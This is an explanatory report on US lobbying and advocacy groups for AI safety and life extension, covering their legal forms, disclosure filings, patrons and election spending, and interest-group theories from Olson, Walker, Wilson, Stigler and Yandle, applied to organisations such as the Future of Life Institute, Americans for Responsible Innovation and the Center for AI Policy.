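# Lobby and Advocacy Groups for AI Safety and Transhumanist Technology, Compared with Earlier Technology Lobbies

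## What counts as a lobby, and who has formed one

AI safety lobbying is the organised effort to get governments to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. A much smaller lobby pursues the goals of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend life and enhance human abilities. In Washington, transhumanists mostly ask for research money and faster approval of anti-ageing drugs.

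The AI safety lobby is much larger than the transhumanist lobby. AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 US elections by mid-October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives (A4LI), which lobbies Congress for longer healthy lives, had five employees and revenue of $625,459 in fiscal 2023, according to a Cause IQ profile based on tax filings (*The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives*). The AI safety money is also recent. In March 2024 Mark Beall, a co-author of a government-commissioned report on AI risk, launched an AI safety committee to spend on elections, which he believed was the first of its kind. He told VentureBeat that he hoped to raise "millions of dollars" (*Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*).

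### Lobbying, advocacy and patrons

Lobbying is trying to influence a specific law, rule or budget by contacting officials or their staff. Advocacy is broader and includes any organised effort to change policy, such as public campaigns, protest, research and litigation. Disclosure laws mostly cover lobbying. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, started a public campaign called Protect What's Human in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The campaign could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Such advertising is aimed at voters, so little of it has to appear in federal lobbying reports.

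Firms in an industry often fund a trade association to represent their shared interests. Most AI safety groups have no such paying members, so they depend on patrons, meaning foundations, companies, governments or rich individuals whose money starts or sustains an advocacy group. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records that the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $3 million over two years for a single advocacy group. Curi says the foundation has funded AI safety groups for years and has close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

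### The legal forms

American advocates choose among three main legal forms, and each one trades a privilege for a restriction.

A 501(c)(3), named after a paragraph of the US tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely and may lobby only to a limited extent. The IRS, the US tax authority, forbids lobbying from becoming "a substantial part" of a charity's activities. That phrase has no numerical definition, but many charities can choose a fixed spending cap instead.

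A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit, and the IRS accepts lobbying as its sole activity. Like labour unions and trade associations, it may also campaign in elections so long as campaigning is not its primary activity (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Its donors cannot deduct their contributions, but they can generally remain anonymous.

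A super PAC is a committee that exists to influence elections. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but it cannot give to them directly or coordinate with their campaigns. It must name its donors.

No organisation can be all three at once, so people who want all three set up several. The clearest case in AI safety is the group of organisations around Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) that lobbies for particular bills, in late 2023. Its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, does policy research and teaches policymakers about AI. The charity's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* describes this split. Carson also leads Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), with Chris Stewart,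 a former Republican congressman from Utah. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both.

| Form | Example around Carson | Tax-deductible gifts | Lobbying | Election spending | Donors public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) | Center for Responsible Innovation | Yes | Limited | None | Generally no |
| 501(c)(4) | ARI; Public First Action | No | Unlimited | Allowed if not the primary activity | Generally no |
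| Super PAC | Public First; Jobs and Democracy; Defending Our Values | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited, without coordination | Yes |

ARI and Public First are legally separate, and Carson is the main link between them. ARI also has its own political committee, ARI PAC, which filed a report with the FEC (2026), the federal election regulator.

Under IRS rules, a charity that loses its status by lobbying too much cannot then become a 501(c)(4). Anyone who expects to lobby heavily therefore needs to set up a separate 501(c)(4) beforehand.

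The arrangement also allows donors to go undisclosed. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Transformer, a publication on AI politics, worked out that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed, and it had specified that its $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million came from somebody else. Transformer noted that the main industry super PAC names all its donors, although that super PAC funds an anonymous 501(c)(4) of its own. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC, called the structure "pretty standard", which it is, but it is awkward for a group whose first demand of AI companies is transparency.

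### What the filings require

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines paid lobbyists narrowly. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for an employer or client on lobbying over a three-month period, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's registration thresholds increase for lobbyist employers and lobbying firms* (2025). An organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A lobbying firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. The Clerk of the House has applied both thresholds since January 2025.

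A registration form, such as the one for ARI at the Clerk of the House, lists the client, its business, and each lobbyist's name and any senior government posts held in the previous twenty years. Quarterly reports add the money, the issues, and the chambers or agencies contacted. Lobbyists do not have to name the officials they met or disclose which side they took. Someone who spends a tenth of the week meeting senators doesn't count as a lobbyist. A low total may mean little lobbying, or lobbying by people who spend too little of their time on it to count as lobbyists.

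Tax law defines lobbying differently. The IRS counts attempts to influence legislation, including bills in Congress or a state legislature, local ordinances and ballot measures. It does not count pressing an agency over a regulation, though the disclosure act does cover contacts with senior executive officials. A charity could spend a good part of its budget persuading the Commerce Department about AI rules without any of that spending counting toward its tax-law lobbying limit, and might still have to register as a lobbying organisation.

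Election filings reveal more, but they don't always identify the original donor. Super PACs report each sizeable donor's name, employer and amount to the FEC. The entries for the Public First super PAC, as collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), include $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, who also works there. Another $1 million came from "Public First Action Inc.", whose own donors the entries don't name. By early December 2026, the super PAC had reported no direct spending on candidates, but it had passed $2 million to its Democratic sister committee. Adding up what every committee raised would count that $2 million twice.

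The European Union's Transparency Register rests on a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Its main sanction is loss of access, so a lobbyist who has not registered cannot get a pass to the Parliament or a meeting with a commissioner. Registrants estimate their yearly lobbying costs, declare how many people do the work, and list the EU laws they track. Nonprofits also name their main funders. The register covers position papers and public campaigns aimed at EU policy as well as meetings. Its cost figures therefore include activity that US lobbying reports leave out, and a group's EU and US totals are not comparable.

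### The camps

**AI safety groups** aim mainly to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. They include ARI, the Future of Life Institute and the Public First network. All of them want binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful models. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, says they also want both parties to treat the issue as their own. Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

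**AI companies and investors** lobby through their own staff, trade associations and super PACs. The largest super PAC is Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund. It favours a single federal law that would preempt (cancel or block) the states' own AI laws. Gage puts federal election spending up to 6 November 2026 at $27.9 million for this side's super PACs and $44.4 million for those favouring regulation. But Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reported that Meta separately put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills.

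**Critics of present harms** include civil rights, labour and consumer organisations such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the AFL-CIO union federation and Public Citizen. They object to discrimination by automated systems, surveillance of workers, fraud and harm to children. Most predate the AI debate and treat AI as one subject among many, so their AI work is hard to separate out in any filing. Gage found that the "AI ethics" faction had influence in 2026 but no election money. Some unions, however, did give election money through a group that also draws on AI workers.

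**Opponents of data centres** are mostly residents who fight over electricity, water, noise and land. They are more a large number of local campaigns than a lobby, and they have supporters in both parties. By Gage's count, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 2026, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. However, these votes are weak evidence of what people want done about AI models.

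**Transhumanist and life-extension groups** rarely use the word "transhumanist" with legislators. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, a 501(c)(4), talks about "healthy human lifespan". It wants more federal money for research on ageing and a faster approval pathway for drugs that target it. The Alliance reports that the California Senate unanimously adopted a resolution in June 2026 recognising ageing as a major driver of chronic disease. Such a resolution calls for investment but does not provide any. The Alliance's founder, Dylan Livingston, has built a small version of the Carson arrangement. Livingston also chairs a political committee, LongeviPAC, according to the FEC's *Statement of Organization* (2024), and a 501(c)(3) for students, according to The Org's *Dylan Livingston*.

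### Where the camps overlap

Anthropic sells AI models that new rules would bind, and it is also a leading funder of the people asking for those rules. It had given Public First Action $40 million by November 2026, according to Gage's figures. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money, reports that critics suspect the company wants policies that would help its business. Funding records cannot show whether they are right, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology could make the same donations as one that wanted to burden its rivals.

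The Center for Responsible Innovation says that neither it nor ARI takes money from industry. That can be true even though Anthropic largely funds Carson's other organisation. Whether AI safety lobbying is independent of the AI industry therefore depends a lot on the organisation.

Employees don't always follow their employers either. Brockman funded Leading the Future, but OpenAI staff have given to the safety side. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million partly because of a revolt inside the company, Curi reported.

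Guardrails Alliance is harder to classify. It launched in June 2026 with money from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). Curi calls it an AI safety group, while Gage puts it among the "AI populists", whose complaint is about who controls the technology. Guardrails had raised $11.7 million by October, so counting it as a safety group noticeably increases any total for "AI safety money".

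Arguments, like money, pass between different lobbies. When Representative Lori Trahan drafted a federal AI bill that included preemption, ARI ran advertisements against her that linked preemption to civil rights violations and school shootings. The advertisements did not address the bill's safety merits, as Leicht complained in *The flood*.

### A shared origin

Some of the same people started both AI safety and transhumanism. In 1992 the philosopher Max More and a colleague who wrote as Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute. Its mailing list brought together people who expected technology to end ageing and produce machines smarter than humans. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, in 1998.

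Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young regular on the Extropian list, set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" was the moment when machines would overtake human intelligence, and the institute's first purpose was to bring it about sooner. Yudkowsky then came to think that a superhuman machine would not be benevolent unless its makers worked out how to make it so. The institute turned to that problem and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom followed a similar course. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence*, a widely read book on the dangers of such machines, in 2014. The investor Peter Thiel funded both Yudkowsky's institute and research on ageing.

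The early organisations changed direction less than it seems. Someone who expects superhuman AI to cure ageing already believes it would be powerful enough to do enormous damage. The organisations kept that belief but changed their minds about what would happen by default.

Many of the people who now lobby on AI were never part of those circles. Carson came from Congress, and the teachers' unions behind Guardrails Alliance came from labour politics. They can support a law on AI without holding any view on life extension.

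## What theories of interest groups predict

A law that made AI safer would protect people who never donated to the campaign for it, and federal research that slowed ageing would help people who had never heard of the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives. Economists call these benefits collective goods, meaning that once they exist, nobody can withhold them from people who didn't pay. Collective goods are hard to raise money for, and most theories of lobbying start from that difficulty.

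### Why small groups organise more easily

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups of people with a shared interest normally won't band together to pursue it, even if every member agrees about the goal, though small groups often do. This challenged the common assumption that people who share an interest will organize to pursue it.

Suppose a proposed rule would save 100 million people $2 each, and ten firms would each gain $10 million from blocking it. The public has $200 million at stake and the firms have $100 million, so on these numbers the rule should pass. Suppose also that a campaign big enough to decide the outcome costs $5 million. Any one of the firms could pay for it alone and come out $5 million ahead, while a citizen who did so would lose $4,999,998. Citizens could cover the bill with five cents each, but if the rule passes, each gets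 the $2 whether or not they contribute, and asking 100 million people for five cents would probably cost more than it brought in.

Citizens with little at stake have no selfish reason to give even a dollar. For someone who cares only about their own gain, a dollar is worth giving if it raises the chance of winning by more than one dollar divided by their stake. That threshold is one in ten million for a firm with $10 million at stake but one in two for a citizen with $2 at stake, and no single dollar raises a national campaign's chances that much.

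In Olson's terms the ten firms are a privileged group, because at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost. If the campaign cost $30 million, no firm would pay for it alone, and the ten would be an intermediate group. They might split the bill, since each would notice if another stopped paying, or they might fail to agree. The 100 million citizens are a latent group, in which nobody notices whether any one member helps. Such a group needs selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributes. The American Medical Association, for example, gave its members a journal and help in defending malpractice suits. Olson regarded its political power as a by-product of those services.

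Single industries have this advantage. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole, however, is a latent group like any other, and it failed to stop progressive taxation while particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes. By the same logic, a handful of leading AI developers should organise far more easily than the many thousands of firms that only use their models.

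Olson admitted that the theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own supporters. The theory could cover them if the warm feeling of giving counted as a private reward, but Olson saw that no evidence could then refute it. A footnote on utopian movements is more relevant to AI safety and transhumanism. Olson wrote that if people expect an infinite benefit, even a minute share of it could justify a contribution from one member of a huge group. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, or medicine to end death, could reason the same way.

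That doesn't explain much, because everybody alive would have the same enormous stake and hardly anybody gives. Donors differ from everyone else in believing the claim, and Olson had no theory of how people form beliefs.

### Patrons

By 1980 Washington had many interest groups that Olson's theory predicted would not exist. Jack Walker sent questionnaires to 913 national associations for *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) and got usable answers from 564. About a fifth were citizen groups, open to anyone regardless of occupation, and half of those were founded after 1960.

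Walker first checked whether citizen groups had grown by selling selective benefits, as Olson would have expected. A few had. The American Association of Retired Persons and its sister organization for teachers grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979 by offering medical insurance, discounts and tours. But only about 15% of citizen groups offered insurance, and citizen groups got only around 1% of their revenue from commissions and personal services.

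Outside financial help had enabled 89% of the citizen groups to begin operations, compared with 34% of the groups whose members worked in profit-making business. Citizen groups also relied more on outside money after they were founded. In 1980 the average citizen group got 36% of its revenue from dues and 43% from outside gifts and grants, while the average business group got 77% from dues and 3% from outside gifts and grants.

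Rich individuals took the most risks. Of the groups that individuals supported, 42% had received that support as start-up money with no other type of patron involved. The figure was 16% for foundations and 13% for government agencies, which mostly waited until a group had a track record.

Patrons can also end the groups they help start by withdrawing their funding. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group, had over 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income came from the United Auto Workers union. The union stopped its grants when the group became too extreme for it, and the group's central staff collapsed almost at once.

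The main limitation of Walker's survey is that it covered only groups that still existed in 1980, so it doesn't show how many citizen groups failed because they lacked a patron, or how many managed without one and then failed for other reasons. It also left out unions and individual firms. Business groups have patrons too, in a sense. In 1981, the average member of the US Chamber of Commerce paid about $265 a year, while a few big corporations paid more than $75,000.

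How patrons affect a group's opinions is less clear. Of the groups with government money, 46% wanted more government intervention, compared with 21% of those without. Walker took this as a sign that agencies choose groups that already agree with them. That is plausible, but a single survey can't rule out that groups adjust their views to suit their funders. The same ambiguity will arise with any AI safety group that depends on one foundation or company.

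*Resources and Agendas* (2021), which revisits Walker's later work, describes how groups organise either by drawing on an existing membership or by finding a patron or other resources. The unions behind Guardrails Alliance can draw on their members, but most AI safety groups have to find a patron or other resources. Walker also found that laws lead to new groups. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in the survey formed after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare, so new AI groups should form after a major AI law as well as before it.

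### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that organised industries always win. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test the theory that industries control their regulators, according to Contemporary Thinkers' account of his 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*. He then sorted policies by whether people perceive the costs and the benefits as falling on a few or on many.

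| | Few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Few gain** | Interest-group politics | Client politics |
| **Many gain** | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

The case of the ten firms and the $2 savings is an example of entrepreneurial politics. Such a rule passes only if somebody, perhaps a senator or a campaigner, rouses people who each have little to gain. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes this kind of politics as unexpectedly powerful in America between 1966 and 1994. Client politics is the reverse, as when a tax loophole benefits a few firms and everyone else pays slightly more without noticing.

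The grid works for particular policies better than for whole technologies, because one technology can produce several different fights.

| Policy | Main winners | Main losers | Likely type | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public support for nuclear power | Reactor makers, utilities | Taxpayers | Client | People near a planned reactor may see a large personal cost |
| Stricter nuclear safety rules | The public | The nuclear industry | Entrepreneurial | Rival energy producers may gain |
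| Approval of GM crops | Seed companies, some farmers | Consumers who fear them | Client | Organic growers may lose a lot |
| Public money for life extension | Everyone who ages | Taxpayers | Majoritarian | Researchers and drug firms get the money first |
| Safety rules for advanced AI | The public | A few developers | Entrepreneurial | Some developers favour rules and fund their advocates |

AI's classification is the least certain. Both sides now have super PACs, which looks more like interest-group politics, though that may simply be what successful political entrepreneurs produce. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter, notes that a political entrepreneur who organises the unorganised side turns one kind of politics into the other. Changing perceptions could shift AI's classification again, because workers who expect to lose their jobs to it have much more than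 $2 at stake.

Life extension is a doubtful case for another reason. Politicians would hardly need a lobby to tell them about the benefits if everyone already thought they were large. If only researchers and biotechnology firms care, the campaign for more funding is client politics, even though it claims to benefit everyone.

The same chapter raises a more basic objection, that politics itself decides where costs fall, so an explanation can't start from them. A firm that wins an exemption by lobbying, for example, changes who bears the costs. The chapter therefore sorts issues by which sides have organised. This avoids the circularity, but the resulting grid can't predict which sides will organise.

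### Capture, and the company it keeps

The theory that Wilson's students tested came mainly from Chicago. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

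Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash has limited appeal because a subsidy draws in new firms that then share it, unless a barrier keeps them out. Stigler noted that the federal board regulating airlines had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such policies because learning about each one would take more effort than the savings are worth, and politicians need the votes and money that an industry can supply.

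As a test, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States allowed heavier trucks where more farms had trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were better. Together the three factors accounted for half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that interests mattered, but good roads can carry heavier trucks, so part of the pattern is also consistent with states protecting their highways.

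Organised opponents could delay the regulation an industry wanted. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, which Stigler attributed to livestock farmers being a well-defined group of customers who would have paid the higher fees. Small firms also gained more from regulation than the popular version of regulatory capture implies. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%.

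An anniversary essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims", citing his line about acquired regulation as the prime example. The economist Sam Peltzman kept a milder form of Stigler's idea. Some rules improve health or safety and still favour big companies, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug firms can more easily afford the trials that prove a medicine safe and effective than small ones can, and many small banks closed because of the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms.

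Peltzman's version is the most useful for AI because it allows a rule to both reduce danger and protect incumbents. On this view, the details of a bill matter more than who supports it. An expensive licence that every newcomer needs would suit established developers. A rule that binds only the few largest developers is much less obviously in their interest.

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how a rule that enriches a particular group can still win public support. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same laws because they remove legal competition for the day. The Baptists give a respectable reason for the laws, and the two groups don't need to meet. Regulators are also content because a uniform closing time is easy to enforce.

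Yandle got the idea while reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, when he found that some industry representatives feared losing costly rules. He argues that such alliances do best when the public has a broad worry and the "solution" to it moves money to a particular group. They weaken when technology or prices change. For instance, AT&T's telephone monopoly became less valuable to the company once satellites and computers offered better business than the wires the monopoly protected. An AI company could likewise turn against a rule it once wanted.

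The theory's weakness is that almost every rule makes somebody richer, so a determined critic can almost always find a bootlegger. Yandle noted in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that scholars had already applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. A fair test would look for a firm that pressed for the details of a rule that would profit it and opposed a version that met the campaigners' demands without those details. Critics who say that AI safety groups serve incumbent firms need this kind of evidence.

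### Lobbying friends

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them. They described lobbying as a "matching grant" of policy information, political intelligence and labour to carefully chosen legislators. If lobbyists instead bought votes or changed minds, they would have little reason to spend time on these allies.

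A representative may care about AI but have a small staff and twenty other issues to deal with. A lobbyist who drafts amendments and finds out how colleagues intend to vote lets that office get more done on AI with each hour it spends. The representative still has to put in the hours, so the lobbyist's help works like a matching grant. The same help is useless to an opponent, who doesn't want the work done.

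Lobbying of this kind could have large effects without changing any votes. The effects would appear in the number of bills drafted and hearings held, so studies of whether money buys policy can miss them if they count only votes. This kind of lobbying also gives a small group of experts a way to influence policy, provided that at least one legislator already shares their goals. Industry can likewise help legislators who share its goals, and it has more staff to do so.

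### Changing the venue

The history of nuclear power in the United States suggests that an industry's hold on its regulator may not last, although Stigler's theory makes it look permanent. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, traced how nuclear policy moved between institutions. A chapter of their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability*, covers the rise and fall of the industry's "policy monopoly", a small circle of officials, legislators and firms that controls an issue and shares a favourable picture of it.

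The public's view of a technology and the institutions that handle it reinforce each other. While people see the technology as a technical matter, specialists handle it in one agency or committee. If people start to see it as a danger, other committees, courts and state governments find reasons to take it up, including some with no ties to the industry. Their attention produces more bad news, which draws in still more institutions. Baumgartner and Jones call the end of this process "subsystem collapse". The losing side can speed up the process by taking its complaint to whichever institution is most sympathetic.

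Industry can also try to change where policy is made. A federal law that preempted state AI rules would close fifty state venues at once, which helps explain why Leading the Future wants such a law. Baumgartner and Jones built their theory partly on the nuclear case, so that case can't count as an independent test of it, and biotechnology and AI are fairer tests.

### Predictions to test

- The firms with the most at stake should organise first, industry by industry. The wider public should organise late, if at all. If an AI safety group reached Washington before the industry did, Olson's theory would be in trouble unless a patron had paid for the trip.
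- A few large firms should pay for most of the industry's lobbying. A few patrons should pay for the other side, with rich individuals taking the early risks. An AI safety group that lived mainly on small membership dues would be evidence against Walker.
- Industry should prefer an insider strategy, meaning private contact with officials, in venues that it knows well. Its opponents should begin with an outsider strategy of public pressure, and turn to insider work as they find legislators worth helping. Heavy public advertising by an industry suggests that it can no longer settle the matter privately.
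- The weaker side should win mainly when an accident or scandal changes how people see the technology and a venue outside the industry's control is open. A patron makes this likelier, and so does a split in the industry that leaves some firms better off under the rule. Rules won in this way should weaken once attention fades, unless an organised group stays behind to defend them.

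## How AI safety groups formed and how they work

For about two decades, organisations that worried about advanced AI mostly did research. Neither MIRI nor the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford existed to lobby. MIRI worked on the mathematics of how a superhuman machine might reason. The Oxford institute, whose funders included Elon Musk, studied long-term dangers until the university closed it in April 2024. The closure followed a freeze on fundraising and hiring that the philosophy faculty imposed in 2020, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*.

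The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, was more politically active. Musk gave the seed money for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety, according to FLI's *Finances*. The institute also campaigned against autonomous weapons and pressed the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act. But hardly anyone in Washington worked full-time to warn Congress that AI could cause a catastrophe.

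### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement asked for no particular policy, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it along with academics who wanted to regulate their companies.

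Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran the Center for AI Policy, thinks Congress was ready to act that spring and the movement wasted the chance because it had no concrete policy to offer and no network in Washington to argue for one. This view suits someone raising money for a lobbying group, but it fits the founding dates well, since five of the eight groups described below started in 2023.

### The lobbying groups

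The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Most of them left after the group hired its first professional staff that winter. By January 2025 it had ten employees, including several with long experience of Congress, and it did all its lobbying itself.

Cause IQ dates the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, to July 2023. The fund had only four employees in 2024 but spent $2.4 million, according to tax data compiled by Siviq. Less than a quarter of that went to its employees, while nearly three quarters went to outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors. Staff numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much lobbying a group can do.

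The CAIS Action Fund's 2024 tax return describes its purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI. The fund's website puts more weight on American leadership and national security. The fund wants stricter enforcement of chip export controls, fewer regulatory hurdles for American chip manufacturers, and "geofencing", meaning hardware that stops a chip working in an unauthorised country. A Republican office could back most of this without accepting that AI might escape human control.

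Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Brad Carson's group, covers present harms and national security as well as emerging dangers. Its principles include building up the government's ability to regulate and avoiding regulatory capture, according to its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. ARI also hires outside firms. It has spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress.

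Encode predates the 2023 wave. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while still at school in California, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk scores. It later took up catastrophic risk and co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, with the CAIS Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel that year, then moved to Encode.

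PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023, when the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started organising protests for a halt to AI development. A separate American organisation, PauseAI US, combines local volunteer groups with direct lobbying. ControlAI, in London, grew out of the AI safety company Conjecture in 2023.

The Alliance for Secure AI launched in June 2025, according to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser in the conservative Tea Party movement and has run Republican congressional campaigns. The Alliance began with a six-figure advertising campaign that used different messages for different political audiences.

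| Group | Founded | Legal form | Staff | Known funders | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 501(c)(3), with a separate 501(c)(4) | $5.0 million in staff costs, 2025 | Vitalik Buterin, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees |
| Encode | 2020 | 501(c)(4) | About 3 in 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund | State and federal AI safety laws |
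| Center for AI Policy | June 2023; closed 2025 | 501(c)(4) | 10 at its peak | Survival and Flourishing Fund, individuals | Compulsory audits, with power to block a release |
| CAIS Action Fund | July 2023 | 501(c)(4) | 4 in 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund; most donors not public | Chip controls and protection against misuse |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Dutch nonprofit; separate US organisation | Mostly volunteers | Survival and Flourishing Fund, individuals | A treaty halting development until AI is safe |
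| ControlAI | 2023 | London-based nonprofit | Fewer than 15 in early 2026 | No major donor public | A prohibition on superintelligence |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Late 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Largest Washington team in 2025 | Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action | Rules in proportion to risk, and a government able to enforce them |
| Alliance for Secure AI | 2025 | 501(c)(3) | At least 3 | Need not be public | Federal minimum rules that states may exceed; since November 2026, a freeze on new models |

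"Superintelligence" in the table means AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly everything.

### Patrons

Rich individuals took the early risks in AI safety, as in Walker's survey. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave FLI $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*.

That money is hard to trace in the tax returns. Figures from Siviq imply that the charity's revenue in 2021 was only about $550 million, perhaps because the coins were worth less by the time it sold them. Its assets then fell from about $537 million to $6.3 million in 2024. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists expenses of only $17.4 million for 2024, so most of the money must have gone to other entities rather than ordinary operations. FLI says that part of the gift serves as an endowment, and that such funds covered its deficit in 2025.

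FLI funds other charities as well as doing its own advocacy. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to them. It refuses money from governments, big technology firms and AI developers, and names Anthropic among them. Buterin has denied that his gift means he has any part in FLI's policy decisions, as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reported. His denial is easier to believe because he attached no conditions to the gift, so FLI doesn't need to please him every year to keep its staff.

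Most of the other groups do need to renew their grants. The largest foundation in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grant to ARI probably went through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which gave ARI $2.9 million, according to the nonprofit database Impala. Foundations often can't give to a 501(c)(4), or can do so only with difficulty, which is one reason AI safety research gets much more money than AI safety lobbying.

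The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been more willing to pay for lobbying. Its main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who sits on FLI's board. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a group can refuse all company money and still have a backer who profits if an AI company does well. ControlAI's backers are harder to identify. Longterm Wiki lists no major funder that the group has disclosed, but the site is machine-written and therefore a weak source.

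### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

In 2024 CAIP could raise money faster than it could hire. Green-Lowe recalled donors writing six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were among the funders that turned it down. By May it had about $150,000 in cash and monthly costs of $133,000. The group shut down for lack of money, as Kraus told readers of its newsletter in *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

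That explains little, because the funders had money and chose to spend it elsewhere. Green-Lowe said that none of them shared a specific criticism. Some had found more promising projects or stopped believing that politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. The group did have weaknesses. It hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members partly because of disagreements over its direction.

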